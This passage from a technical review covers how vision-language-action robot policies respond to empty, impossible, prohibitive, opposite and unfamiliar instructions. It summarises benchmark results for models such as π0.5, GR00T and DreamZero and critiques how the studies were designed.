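| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% |

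The standard success rate misses most of this activity because it counts only the task that the starting state belongs to. With an empty instruction, π0.5 scored 9.0% by that measure but completed some task in 94.0% of trials, most often putting the bowl on the plate. SmolVLA completed almost nothing, but in 198 of 200 trials with an empty instruction, its gripper touched the stove before anything else.

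Each checkpoint favoured one or two tasks. These differed between checkpoints even though the scenes were the same, so the preference must come partly from training. At least for GR00T, the preference is only a tendency, since the same starting state led to the same outcome in only 47% to 65% of cases when the random noise changed.

Jang and colleagues also gave the two GR00T checkpoints requests that the robot could not carry out, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". The robot moved in all 400 trials. It completed some task in 61.0% of trials with the researchers' version and 73.0% with Nvidia's. The researchers' version had similar completion rates with an empty instruction and with requests for absent objects (63.5%). Nvidia's version completed a task in only 43.5% of trials with an empty instruction, so the familiar object names may have triggered some of the additional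 completions.

When the instruction named another of the ten tasks, the same two checkpoints completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of trials. Jang and colleagues conclude that the instruction selects the task but does not control whether the robot starts. The data support this well but come from two closely related checkpoints in one simulated kitchen.

### Three attempts to keep the robot still

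Jang and colleagues first put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. The robot still acted in every trial with every checkpoint, and with three checkpoints it completed more unrequested tasks than before. The added sentence also disrupted how the robot followed ordinary instructions, most severely for SmolVLA.

This sentence resembles a prohibition, but it is conditional, and the researchers tried only one wording. They did not test a direct prohibition such as "do not pick up the cup", so the study is only indirect evidence of how policies respond to one. A policy that moves after every sentence would presumably move after a prohibition too, but the results don't show whether it would reach for the cup.

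Their second method, a gate, leaves the policy unchanged and decides at the start of a trial whether to let it act:

1. The policy predicts one chunk of actions for the given instruction and another for an empty one.
2. A program measures the distance between the chunks, d = (1/H) Σₖ ‖ (aₖ(ℓ) − aₖ(∅)) / σ ‖. Here H is the number of actions in a chunk, aₖ(ℓ) and aₖ(∅) are the k-th actions for the given and the empty instruction, and σ scales each movement value by its usual spread.
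3. If d is no greater than a threshold, the robot holds still for the whole trial. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances that random noise alone produces when the instruction stays the same.

The last column below gives the range of non-start rates with the gate across the empty instruction, "do something" and "xxx".

| Checkpoint | Success, unmodified | Success with the added sentence | Success with the gate | Non-starts with the gate |
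|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 (researchers' version) | 92.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 98.5–100% |
| GR00T N1.7 (Nvidia's version) | 96.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 99.0–100% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% | 66.0–100% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% | 96.0–100% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 100% |

The gate works for every checkpoint except π0.5. It let π0.5 act on "xxx" in 34.0% of trials and wrongly stopped it from acting on 22.0% of ordinary instructions. Those errors were concentrated on three tasks, including the one π0.5 performs most often without an instruction. When that task is requested, π0.5's first movements are very similar to those it makes without an instruction, so the gate can wrongly treat the request as no instruction.

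The gate would probably fail on prohibitions for the opposite reason. If "not" has no effect on a policy, then "do not pick up the cup" changes its first movements as much as "pick up the cup" does, and the gate lets it act. The gate could not easily intervene later either. With the researchers' version of GR00T, 11.1% of the distances between chunks for different tasks fell below the threshold at the first step, but 94.6% did at step 75, so a gate at that point would stop most legitimate tasks.

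The third method trained GR00T to hold still when the instruction named no task. During fine-tuning on 200 demonstrations, each training example had a 15% chance of being changed so that an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters replaced the instruction and the target action became zero arm movement. Jang and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. Across 1,800 trials with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx", the robot never completed a task, and success on ordinary instructions stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%.

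The arm still drifted, because tiny movements added up over 300 steps. Depending on the input, the non-start rate was 87.5% to 100% for one training run but 1.0% to 57.0% for another. When asked for absent objects, the robot started in every trial and completed some task in 66% to 70% of them, about as often as without the training.

Jang and colleagues infer that the policy had learned to recognize inputs without a task, not to judge whether a task is possible. A prohibition contains a verb and an object, just as a task instruction does, so this training would probably not teach the robot to obey one. The result does show that a policy can learn to stay nearly still from a small share of its training examples without losing its skills.

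### Requests that conflict with the scene

A robot that does not complete an impossible request may have abandoned it or tried and failed. To separate these cases, *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) compares each trial of an impossible request with one in which the same policy receives the valid instruction from the same starting state. Its 1,413 impossible requests, adapted from 40 LIBERO tasks, contradict themselves, name absent objects, assume a false spatial relation or ask for something physically infeasible. The researchers tested eight VLAs from five starting states per request.

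Depending on the policy, the robot completed the original task in 22.5% to 77.2% of the trials with impossible requests. Hou and colleagues then looked at cases in which the policy completed the task with the valid instruction but not with the impossible one. Two of their measures were

approach ratio = distance closed to the target, impossible request / distance closed to the target, valid instruction,

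suppression = 1 − (average action size, impossible request / average action size, valid instruction).

A robot that held still would have an approach ratio of 0 and a suppression of 1. The eight policies averaged 0.59 to 0.74 for approach and only 0.13 to 0.37 for suppression. Hou and colleagues call this pattern Failed Persistence, meaning that the robot misses the original goal but keeps moving towards it. They caution that individual failures vary widely and that the label does not fit all of them.

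The robot's path over the first 20 steps also closely resembled its path under the valid instruction, with average similarities of 0.65 to 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. This is weaker evidence, because both paths begin at the same point and have little time to diverge. Scores for a robot that held still or pursued another task would show how much similarity to expect even when the robot does something else.

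Some of the persistence probably comes from policies that act mainly on the scene and hardly use the instruction. OpenVLA, which relies heavily on the instruction in every LIBERO suite, had the largest drop in completing the original task, from 78.7% of trials with valid instructions to 22.5% with impossible ones. π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT rely on the instruction much less in several suites, and they still completed the original task in 77.2% and 71.1% of trials with impossible instructions.

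Hou and colleagues also tried prompting the policy to check each request and not act if it found a conflict. No policy improved on all the measures of movement. OpenVLA's rate of completing the original task under impossible requests fell by 5.4 points, but its success rate on valid requests fell by 20.2 points, so the prompt disrupted the policy more than it made it selective.

A similar prompt works better for planners, models that write out a robot's steps in words. Jang and colleagues note that it made the planners in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) abstain more often. A planner can refuse in a sentence, whereas an ordinary VLA can only output movements. *RationalVLA* (2025) adds a special token that lets a robot policy reject a defective instruction.

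### Stopping a task under way

People often use a prohibition to correct a robot that has already begun a task. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)*, changed the instruction during LIBERO tasks for 13 VLA configurations. Average success was 95.8% on the original tasks but 1.6% when the new instruction named a different object. In closer tests on selected tasks, the policies often finished the original task before turning to the new one.

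Interrupting a robot is probably easier than the 1.6% suggests. These trials use LIBERO-Object, where some policies fetch the usual item even if the instruction names another from the start. The robot's position also matters. When a simple script opened the gripper and moved the arm back before the policy continued, success rose from 2% to 38% for π0.5 and from 8% to 48% for another VLA, DM0.5. Jiang and colleagues also tested cancelled tasks on some of the policies and report the results in a supplement.

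Training a policy to avoid a task does not guarantee that it will stop one already in progress. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let the original OpenVLA-OFT begin a forbidden task and then handed control to versions trained to avoid it. Some of these versions left the stove off when they controlled the robot from the start, but turned it on in every trial when they took over halfway. Others left a bottle task unfinished but dropped the bottle.

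The proposed remedy, SAFI, uses demonstrations of the forbidden task but replaces the recorded actions with ones that stop the arm and keep the gripper's current command. Demonstrations of other tasks keep their original actions. After a takeover, the original policy completed the forbidden task in 99.7% of trials and the SAFI version in 1.3%, with no recorded drops. The SAFI version still completed 96.9% and 93.1% of trials on permitted tasks in two LIBERO suites.

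SAFI shows that a VLA can learn to hold still even while gripping an object, at least in simulated tasks where holding still is a safe response. It does not test prohibitions given in language. The instruction is still to do the forbidden task, and the ban is trained into the policy, so a person could not impose or lift it by speaking.

Systems that do respond to spoken corrections add a component above the action expert. In *Hi Robot*, Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025) placed a second vision-language model above π0. The upper model receives the camera images and the person's words and sends π0 a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", which it updates every second and whenever the person speaks. When someone said "that's not trash", the robot put the bowl back down. π0 alone did not react to such remarks. Even after training on the same artificial dialogues as the upper model,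 π0 often went back to clearing everything.

The upper model in effect turns an objection into something π0 can do, much as Qwen rewrote exclusions for π0.5. The main results are scores for whole tasks, with 20 trials per task and method, so they don't include a separate success rate for "leave it alone" or a plain "stop".

*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu et al., 2025) tested "stop" directly on a humanoid robot, which halted in all 30 trials. The system runs two copies of a VLA so that one can listen while the other acts. When the listening copy receives a stop request, it outputs a special halt token. Ordinary software then ends the other copy's action loop and sends the robot a final halt command, so the action expert never has to generate actions that keep the robot still.

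VITA-E learned to halt from training examples in which "Stop!" interrupts a recorded task. In a separate test, the underlying model responded correctly to none of the emergency stops before this training and to all of them afterwards. The VITA-E paper reports no trials with sentences such as "don't stop", so a system that reacted only to the word "stop" could have scored just as well. Halting immediately can also be unsafe, since a badly timed stop can make the robot drop what it is holding. *CIRRA* (2026), a system for household robots, therefore marks some skills as interruptible only at a safe point or not at all.

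## Opposite instructions such as open and close

"Close the drawer" and "do not open the drawer" both rule out opening the drawer, but only "close the drawer" requires the robot to shut it. If the drawer is ajar, a robot that holds still obeys only "do not open the drawer". A policy that has learned to push drawers shut when it receives the word "close" can follow "close the drawer" without being able to process "not".

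Opposite instructions for manipulation fall mainly into three groups:

- **State pairs** change the condition of an object, as "open" and "close" or "turn on" and "turn off" do.
- **Transfer pairs** move an object across a boundary, as in "put the block in the drawer" and "take the block out".
- **Direction pairs** steer the hand, as in "move left" and "move right". The same words can also pick out a target, as in "the left plate".

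Opposite instructions that change an object's state (open and close) or move it into or out of a container (put in and take out) are hard to test because the scene usually shows which of the two the person wants. A drawer that is already open doesn't need opening, and an empty one has no block to take out. Left and right are easier to test because a robot's hand in mid-air can move either way.

### The half-open drawer

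Robot benchmarks often build this link between scene and verb into their tasks. The simulated benchmark *VLMbench* (2022) sets the drawer's starting position according to the requested action, so a task to open the top drawer begins with that drawer closed. In *Spatial-Language Attention Policies for Efficient Robot Learning* (2023), the instruction "close the drawer" does not specify which drawer, so the robot has to find the open one and push it shut.

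If the robot in the training data always opens closed drawers and closes open ones, the image determines the action and the verb adds no information. A half-open drawer can be moved either way, so if both instructions are equally likely, the verb adds one bit of information that the image doesn't show.

Suppose a robot completes 90% of the movements it attempts. The table gives the expected success rates for a policy that uses the verb and for two that ignore it.

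| Starting position and instruction | Uses the verb | Ignores it and always pulls a half-open drawer | Ignores it and pulls or pushes a half-open drawer at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, "open the drawer" | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fully open, "close the drawer" | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Half-open, "open the drawer" | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Half-open, "close the drawer" | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Average for the half-open drawer | 90% | 45% | 45% |

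Hou and Zhao state the general rule: if k tasks share one scene, a policy that ignores language succeeds in at most 1/k of the trials on average. With a half-open drawer, k is 2. A tester who tried only "open the drawer" could still mistake the policy that always pulls for one that uses the verb. A better measure is

verb effect = P(drawer opened | "open") − P(drawer opened | "close").

It is 90 points for the policy that uses the verb and zero for the other two, whichever action they default to. The tester should also record trials in which the drawer doesn't move, because a policy that stalls when the instruction says "close" would get the same success rates as one that always pulls.

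*Spatial-Language Attention Policies for Efficient Robot Learning* counts a drawer as open once it is at least 50% open, so a half-open drawer could pass the success check before the robot moves. A policy trained only on fully open and fully closed drawers might also fail because the image is unfamiliar. To rule that out, the demonstrations should include people both opening and closing half-open drawers.

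For a transfer pair such as "put the block in" and "take the block out", the equivalent scene has two identical blocks, one inside the drawer and one beside it. Both instructions are then possible, and the image makes neither more likely.

### When only the verb decides

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) ran a test close to this design in *PerturBot*, but without opposites. They chose five pairs of tasks in RoboTwin 2.0 in which the same object allows two operations from the same starting state, such as pressing a stapler and moving it. They set up the scene for one task, gave the instruction for the other, and ran 100 trials per policy. A fine-tuned π0.5 carried out the instructed operation in 36% of trials and the operation the scene was set up for in 52%.

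The verb probably still had some influence. π0.5's published average success rate across the whole benchmark is 82.7% in uncluttered scenes. If it performs about that well on these tasks with their original instructions, changing the verb reduced how often it performed the usual operation by roughly 30 percentage points. Confirming this would require success rates for the same scenes with their original instructions.

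Liu and colleagues then trained π0.5 with three changes to the data: distracting objects edited into the wrist camera's images, detailed captions for each short movement, and relabelled recordings of random and failed movements. The policy now followed the verb in 71% of trials and kept to the usual operation in 19%. Without the captions, the figures were 45% and 43%. The captions name only actions shown in the recordings, so the demonstrations already contained the information the policy needed to tell the verbs apart.

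Hou and Zhao's LangGap benchmark includes a small test of changed actions. In scenes from LIBERO-Spatial, where the usual task is to move a bowl, they instructed the policies to open a drawer instead. π0.5 opened the middle drawer in 13 of 20 trials, the top one in 6 and the bottom one in none. SmolVLA succeeded in 16.7% of trials overall, while π0 and π0-FAST, a variant that outputs action tokens, never succeeded.

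π0.5's results may reflect its training tasks. Opening the middle drawer is a complete task in LIBERO-Goal, and opening the top one is the first half of another. The bottom drawer appears in LIBERO-Long, but there it starts open and the robot has to close it. This would be the drawer problem in miniature, though 20 trials per drawer are too few to establish it. Further training did not help. Hou and Zhao added demonstrations of 16 new tasks that covered every kind of change in the benchmark, including drawer actions, and π0.5's success on the three drawers fell from 31.7% to 3.3%. They report no results for "close".

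When an instruction changes, π0.5 often repeats a familiar behaviour. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes 381 trials of π0.5 with altered instructions or scenes, which people labelled by hand. The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of them and moved without any coherent path in only 4%. In one example, π0.5 carried out the original task even though the verb had changed.

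### Contradictory instructions in ICBench

*Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ICBench, which replaces a few words in LIBERO instructions so that they contradict the scene. Three of the four kinds of change give a false attribute to the object, its destination or both. For example, "the black bowl" becomes "the white bowl". The fourth kind, the only one that concerns opposites, replaces a spatial relation, so that "put the wine bottle on the cabinet" becomes the impossible "put the wine bottle under the cabinet".

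The researchers tested three policies on 30 tasks, with 50 trials for each version of a task. The table shows how often the robot completed the original task. For false attributes, it gives the range across the three kinds of change.

| Suite | Instruction | π0 | π0.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Original | 96.8% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Spatial | False attribute | 89.8–96.2% | 96.2–97.8% | 96.2–97.8% |
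| Spatial | Contradictory relation | 92.4% | 97.6% | 92.4% |
| Object | Original | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Object | False attribute | 90.2–98.2% | 90.4–96.4% | 96.2–99.8% |
| Object | Contradictory relation | 91.6% | 88.2% | 99.6% |
| Goal | Original | 95.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Goal | False attribute | 84.4–90.2% | 90.4–94.2% | 97.8–98.4% |
| Goal | Contradictory relation | 76.4% | 93.6% | 90.2% |

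Zhang and colleagues call the pattern linguistic blindness and attribute it to policies prioritizing visual cues over the instruction. That explanation fits suites where the scene reveals the task, but not LIBERO-Goal, where a policy that ignored the instruction would rarely complete the right task. Keyword triggering explains the LIBERO-Goal results better, because the nouns alone identify each of the ten tasks.

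The results of replacing "on" with "under" support this reading. The contradictory preposition lowered success on LIBERO-Goal by 4.0 points for π0.5 and 7.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* reports drops of 7.2 and 10.4 points for the same policies when paraphrases kept the object names. The figures come from separate experiments, but the change to "under" evidently disrupted these policies no more than harmless rewording did. π0 lost 19.4 points when "under" replaced "on", which could mean that it responds to the preposition or just that the new wording disrupted it.

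ICBench does not show what the policies would do if the opposite instruction were physically possible, because no robot could put the bottle under the cabinet. A fairer test of "on" and "under" would use a table with free space below it.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a remedy that needs no training. While the policy runs, the remedy shifts attention from a few positions that attract too much of it to the words of the instruction. With contradictory relations on LIBERO-Goal, completion of the original task fell to 36.4% for π0 and 58.4% for OpenVLA-OFT but rose slightly for π0.5, to 96.2%. Success with the original instructions hardly changed. On a real arm, π0 with the remedy hovered or closed its gripper on nothing when given contradictory requests. The researchers did not test the remedy on paraphrases, so the robot may have been reacting to any unfamiliar word rather than to the contradiction.

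### Do direction words steer the hand?

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested simple directional instructions in *LA4VLA*. They trained a policy with a one-billion-parameter backbone on short movements paired with instructions such as "transport the object horizontally to the left". They then changed only the image, keeping the instruction and the robot's state fixed. Each row covers 100 cases.

| Image | Moved in the instructed direction | Match with the demonstrated direction (−1 to 1) | Separation of different directions |
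|---|---|---|---|
| The one paired with the instruction | 98% | 0.95 | 2.35 |
| Removed | 63% | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| Another from the same scene | 66% | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| From a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 | 1.03 |

The last column shows the average distance between movements under different direction instructions, divided by the average distance between movements under the same instruction. A value near 1 means that changing the direction word made almost no difference to the movement.

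With the paired image, the policy moved in the instructed direction almost every time, but mostly because of the image. When the image came from a movement the other way, the robot went against the instruction in about two thirds of cases. A policy driven entirely by the image would have done so nearly every time, so something else also had an effect. This could have been the words or the robot's state, which also stayed the same. The position of an arm can hint at where it will go next. The separation values suggest that the words contributed very little without the paired image.

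The policy was small, and the researchers trained it specifically for this test. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in five existing VLAs, including π0. They took failed trials with a simulated arm and had a general vision-language model write a correction for each, such as "move further left", and a reversed version. The VLA then repeated the trial from the same starting point, once with the correction added to the instruction and once with the reverse. A trial counted as following the direction if the hand moved further that way with the correction than with the reverse. The existing VLAs followed the direction in about 53% of trials, where chance is 50%.

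The researchers suspected that the lack of influence came from the training sentences, which describe a whole task and stay the same while the hand moves up, down and sideways. They kept the demonstrations and added a sentence describing the movement in each segment. The policies then followed the instructed direction in about 84% of trials, while control versions given the same amount of training on the original sentences stayed near 53%.

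Following the direction did not reliably turn failed trials into successes. Across the five retrained models, 12.1% of the failed trials succeeded with the correction, 9.6% with its reverse and 14.4% when the robot tried again with different random noise. The improvement also did not extend to other opposites. When Park and colleagues asked the retrained policies to put a spoon on the near or far half of a towel, only 44.4% of the successful placements were on the requested half. The added sentences contain many directions of movement but rarely mention the near or far part of an object.

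A policy can also respond correctly to opposites by relying on a shortcut. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), GR00T N1.6 chose the right object in every trial when the instruction said "top" or "bottom", but in only 5% of trials when it named a colour and the researchers had rearranged the objects. Guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that the policy had linked "red" to a downward movement. It may have linked "bottom" to the same movement, but moving down does lead to the bottom object.

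### Opposites that lie close together

Language models represent words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, which they learn from the contexts in which the words occur. "Open" and "close" occur in much the same contexts, next to words like "drawer", "door" and "window". According to *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), opposites can therefore score as high as synonyms on the usual measure of similarity, and this problem persists in the transformer networks behind current language models.

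This could make it harder for a policy to respond to the verb. Write e for a word's embedding, o for the scene, and L for the steepest rate at which the policy's output changes with the embedding. Then

‖π(o, "open") − π(o, "close")‖ ≤ L · ‖e("open") − e("close")‖.

If the embeddings of "open" and "close" are near each other, the policy needs a large L to produce different movements. Training does not favor a large L unless the demonstrations require different actions for the two words in the same scene.

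Although antonyms have similar embeddings, *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) showed that ordinary embeddings contain enough information to tell antonyms from synonyms, and that a trained network can extract it. A backbone also processes each word together with the rest of the sentence, which may separate opposites further.

The closest evidence from robots is that GR00T reacted strongly when direction words were reversed, although the reversal hardly changed its internal features. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that such words lie close together in the embedding space. If so, GR00T had learned to respond very differently to opposite words despite their similar embeddings. But the suggestion is untested, and the reversed words were modifiers such as "left" in "the left plate", which specify the target rather than the hand's movement.

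Park and colleagues' result also counts against the closeness of the words' embeddings as the main obstacle, since training the same models on new sentences was enough to make direction words effective. No robot experiment appears to have tested the effect of closeness directly. Researchers could train two copies of a policy on the same demonstrations, including half-open drawers, but replace "open" and "close" in one copy's instructions with two unrelated words whose embeddings lie far apart. If closeness matters, that copy should need fewer demonstrations to learn to choose the right action.

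## Verbs the robot was never trained on

A verb missing from a policy's training instructions may describe a movement that the training demonstrations include, or the movement may be new as well. If the training instructions always used "close the drawer", then "shut the drawer" is a new instruction for a familiar movement. "Untie the shoelace" may require a movement that no demonstration contains, so failure alone would not show that the policy misunderstood the verb.

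The verb and the movement can also be new independently of each other:

| | Demonstrated movement | Movement without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Verb in the training instructions | "close the drawer" | "fold the map", after training on shirts |
| Verb absent from them | "shut the drawer" | "untie the shoelace" |

A familiar verb can call for an unfamiliar movement when the object is new. In *Skill Generalization with Verbs*, Ma, Lam and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise 14 verbs, such as "open", "roll" and "lower", from five images of a moving object. They trained it on twelve categories of object and tested it on a thirteenth, repeating this with each category held out in turn. Average accuracy was 76.69%. For "open" and "close", accuracy ranged from 98.0% on ovens to 26.4% on laptops.

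### A new word for a practised movement

Early results for the first case were encouraging. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, introduced a system called LOReL. Unlike a VLA, it uses the instruction only to judge outcomes:

1. A classifier receives a starting image, a later image and the instruction, and estimates whether the change between the images fulfils the instruction. A frozen pretrained language model, DistilBERT, encodes the sentence.
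2. A second network predicts what the camera would see after a given sequence of actions.
3. A planner tries out 200 action sequences in the second network and keeps the tenth that the classifier rates highest. It samples new sequences around those, repeats the process, and sends the best one to the robot.

Nair and colleagues used a simulated table with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs. The training data came from 50,000 episodes of random movement, and a program labelled each episode with whatever had changed. They tested six tasks: opening and closing the drawer, turning the faucet left and right, moving the black mug right and moving the white mug down. They also trained a version that learned language only from these labels.

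| Instruction | Example | Success with the pretrained language model | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "turn faucet left" | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | "rotate faucet left" | 51% | 33% |
| New noun | "move dark cup right" | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun | "shut cabinet" | 47% | 17% |
| Volunteers' own wording | "spin nozzle left" | 46% | 21% |

With the pretrained model, new wording never lowered success by more than 10 points, or 18% of the original rate. Nair and colleagues credit the pretraining, and the last two rows support that explanation. But when only the verb was new, the version without pretraining lost 7 points and the full system lost 5. The version without pretraining had no way to learn that "rotate" means "turn", so it must have identified most of the tasks from the other words. Only the two drawer tasks depend on the verb. In the labels, faucets are only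 ever turned and mugs are only ever moved, so "faucet left" is enough to identify the task.

In LOReL, a new noun reduced success no more than a new verb did. On LIBERO-Para, success for most current policies fell far more when objects were renamed than when the rest of the sentence changed. The systems differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. One possible reason is that Nair and colleagues added random noise to LOReL's sentence features during training, which forced the classifier to give the same answer for slightly different features. Fine-tuning a VLA on one fixed sentence per task does not require this tolerance.

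### Do the object and the scene make the verb redundant?

The usual explanation for why new verbs reduce performance so little is that the object and the scene leave only one sensible action. Results from LOReL's version without pretraining support this, as do tests that remove all specific content from the instruction, including the verb. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, a version of π0 with the paper's run-time correction but no paraphrase training received only the instruction "do something". It completed 96.2% of trials on LIBERO-Object and 79.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, but only 5.4% on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene does not determine the task.

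Real recordings also contain some of this redundancy. Lian and colleagues trained a model on two large collections of real-robot data, BRIDGE and Fractal, once with the instructions and once without. The training error was 0.08 with them and 0.13 without. They call the two comparable, although the second is about 60% higher. The version trained without instructions almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training data. An image can apparently replace the instruction only in scenes that resemble that data.

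If this explanation is right, policies should also struggle when an object allows two operations. In *PerturBot*, π0.5 carried out the usual operation more often than the instructed one. Both were ordinary benchmark tasks, so even a familiar verb often didn't determine which one the policy performed. New verbs therefore seem to do little harm mainly because the verb has little influence on what most policies do, and much less because the policies handle unfamiliar verbs well.

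A direct test would replace verbs with synonyms in scenes of that kind. For example, if a robot can either press a stapler or move it, the tester could change "move the stapler" to "shift the stapler". If the new word lowered the success rate far more there than it does in LIBERO-Goal, redundancy would be the right explanation. No published study appears to have tried this.

### Teaching new movements with generated videos

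A failure is harder to interpret when the movement itself is new, because the robot may understand the instruction but be unable to carry it out. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5 on simulated tasks inside and outside its training set. On the untrained tasks, π0.5 averaged 24% success. In the published examples, it closed a microwave but failed to close a laptop lid, although the verb is the same. It also scored 0% on three of the tasks it had trained on, including fitting a part onto a square peg, and misreading the instruction is an unlikely explanation for those failures.

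Robot data contain few kinds of movement, whereas internet video shows people pouring, ironing and tying knots. Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DREAMGEN*, used a video generator to turn that material into training data:

1. They fine-tuned the generator on 2,884 recordings of a humanoid robot picking things up and putting them down.
2. They gave it a photograph of a scene and an instruction with a new verb, and it produced videos of the robot carrying out the instruction.
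3. An inverse dynamics model, a network that infers the actions between two video frames, added the motor commands. It received no language.
4. They trained a GR00T N1 policy on the generated material alone, with 50 examples for each of 14 new behaviours.

Average success across the 14 behaviours was 43.2%, with scores ranging from 95% for watering flowers and 90% for hitting a keyboard to 15% for lighting a candle and 10% for closing a lunchbox. The same policy trained only on the real pick-and-place recordings averaged 11.2%. It scored zero on eight behaviours, and three others account for most of its average. The scores include partial credit. Picking up the bottle earns half a point for "pour water", which helps to explain how a policy trained only to move objects scored 40% on that task.

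Although the verb did not appear in the human demonstrations, the policy had trained on 50 examples of the behaviour before the test, so DreamGen does not show a policy following an unseen instruction. It was the generator that had to interpret the verb, and its original training had probably included most of these verbs.

Jang and colleagues also asked people to judge whether videos from several generators followed instructions for new behaviours. For WAN2.1, the generator used in most of the robot experiments, 74.5% of the videos did, compared with 21.3% and 14.9% for two others. These ratings used different scenes from the robot experiments and a version of WAN2.1 fine-tuned on only 100 recordings, so the difference between them and the robot's success rate doesn't show how much performance is lost in the policy.

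On motor ability, DreamGen does establish that recordings of picking and placing were enough for the inverse dynamics model to produce usable commands for ironing or unrolling a mat. A robot may therefore have nearly all the hardware and computation it needs for a movement, yet never make that movement when someone asks for it.

### DreamZero

DreamZero moves the video prediction into the policy itself. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, introduced it in February 2026 as a "world action model", which predicts future images and actions together. It has 14 billion parameters and starts from a pretrained video generator. In simplified notation, with v for the coming video, a for the actions, o for the images so far, s for the robot's state and ℓ for the instruction,

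p(v, a | o, s, ℓ) = p(v | o, s, ℓ) · p(a | o, v, s).

The second factor does not contain the instruction, so in this formula the instruction affects the actions only by determining what the robot should see next. In practice, one network produces both the prediction and the actions at once, so the formula is an idealisation.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied recordings from a two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1. They then ran eight trials on each of ten tasks absent from the training data: untying shoelaces, removing a hat from a mannequin, drawing a circle, taking a straw out of a cup, stacking cubes, painting, ironing, shaking hands, folding a map and pulling a cart. They scored task progress, which gives credit for partly finished tasks.

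The baselines were GR00T N1.6 and π0.5. Each came in two versions, one with earlier robot training and one without, and both versions then trained on the same 500 hours. A second experiment used a single Franka arm and the public DROID dataset. Its test had 20 tasks whose verbs do not occur in DROID, with two trials each.

| Test | DreamZero | Best earlier VLA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, trained tasks (progress) | 62.2% | 27.4% | 2.3 |
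| AgiBot, untrained tasks (progress) | 39.5% | 16.3% | 2.4 |
| Franka, absent verbs (progress) | 49% | 33% | 1.5 |
| Franka, absent verbs (tasks completed) | 22.5% | 12.5% | 1.8 |

On the AgiBot, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the earlier models on both trained and untrained tasks. Both DreamZero and the best VLA kept about 60% of their progress when the tasks were new, so DreamZero looks like a much better policy in general, with no special advantage on new verbs. The VLAs without earlier robot training scored below 1% on the new tasks, but they were also close to zero on the trained ones, so their scores can't be used to judge how well they handle new verbs.

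The AgiBot test is also a loose test of new verbs. Ye and colleagues define a task as a movement combined with a type of object, so folding a map counts as new even though the robot had trained on folding shirts, and stacking cubes counts as new even though it had trained on stacking bowls. Many of the instructions also describe the movement. The shoelace instruction is to grasp both loops and move the arms apart until the lace is untied, so a policy could follow most of it without knowing the verb "untie".

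The Franka test is stricter, and DreamZero's lead is smaller there. DreamZero completed 9 of 40 trials, compared with 5 for GR00T N1.6 and 3 for π0.5, and differences this small could be due to chance.

Partial credit also inflates the baselines' scores. According to Ye and colleagues, the pretrained VLAs often reached for an object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, which earns some credit on any task that begins with a grasp. One would expect this from a policy that falls back on its most common training behaviour when the verb is unfamiliar.

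### What the predicted video reveals

Unlike an ordinary VLA, DreamZero predicts a video of the movement it plans to make. Ye and colleagues report that most of its failures began with a wrong video, which the robot then followed faithfully. When asked to pick up a marker and draw a line on a whiteboard, DreamZero predicted a video in which one arm hands the marker to the other, and the robot did exactly that. In another trial, the video showed the robot picking up the bread before opening the oven.

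In such cases the arm can evidently carry out the plan, but the plan is wrong, so poor motor control isn't the cause. Misunderstood language may not be the cause either, because a video model might link "untie" to a loose lace and still be unable to plan how two grippers would loosen it. Ye and colleagues also don't report how many failures there were of each kind.

To improve the plans, the researchers added video for nine of the ten new tasks, using either 12 minutes of people doing them or 20 minutes of another robot doing them. Neither set included motor commands. Average progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3% with the human video and 55.4% with the robot video. If the gains are real, the AgiBot already had much of the necessary motor skill and lacked only examples of what the tasks look like. But the standard errors are between 7.6 and 10.4 points, so gains of 16 and 17 points are not conclusive.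 Adding the videos to the training data also means that those tasks are no longer new to the robot.

A policy that is good at new movements may still be poor at handling new words. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Cosmos Policy, another policy built on a video model, ranked second on LIBERO-Plus but only fifth on LIBERO-Para, which uses paraphrased instructions.

### Do action tokens blur the differences between verbs?

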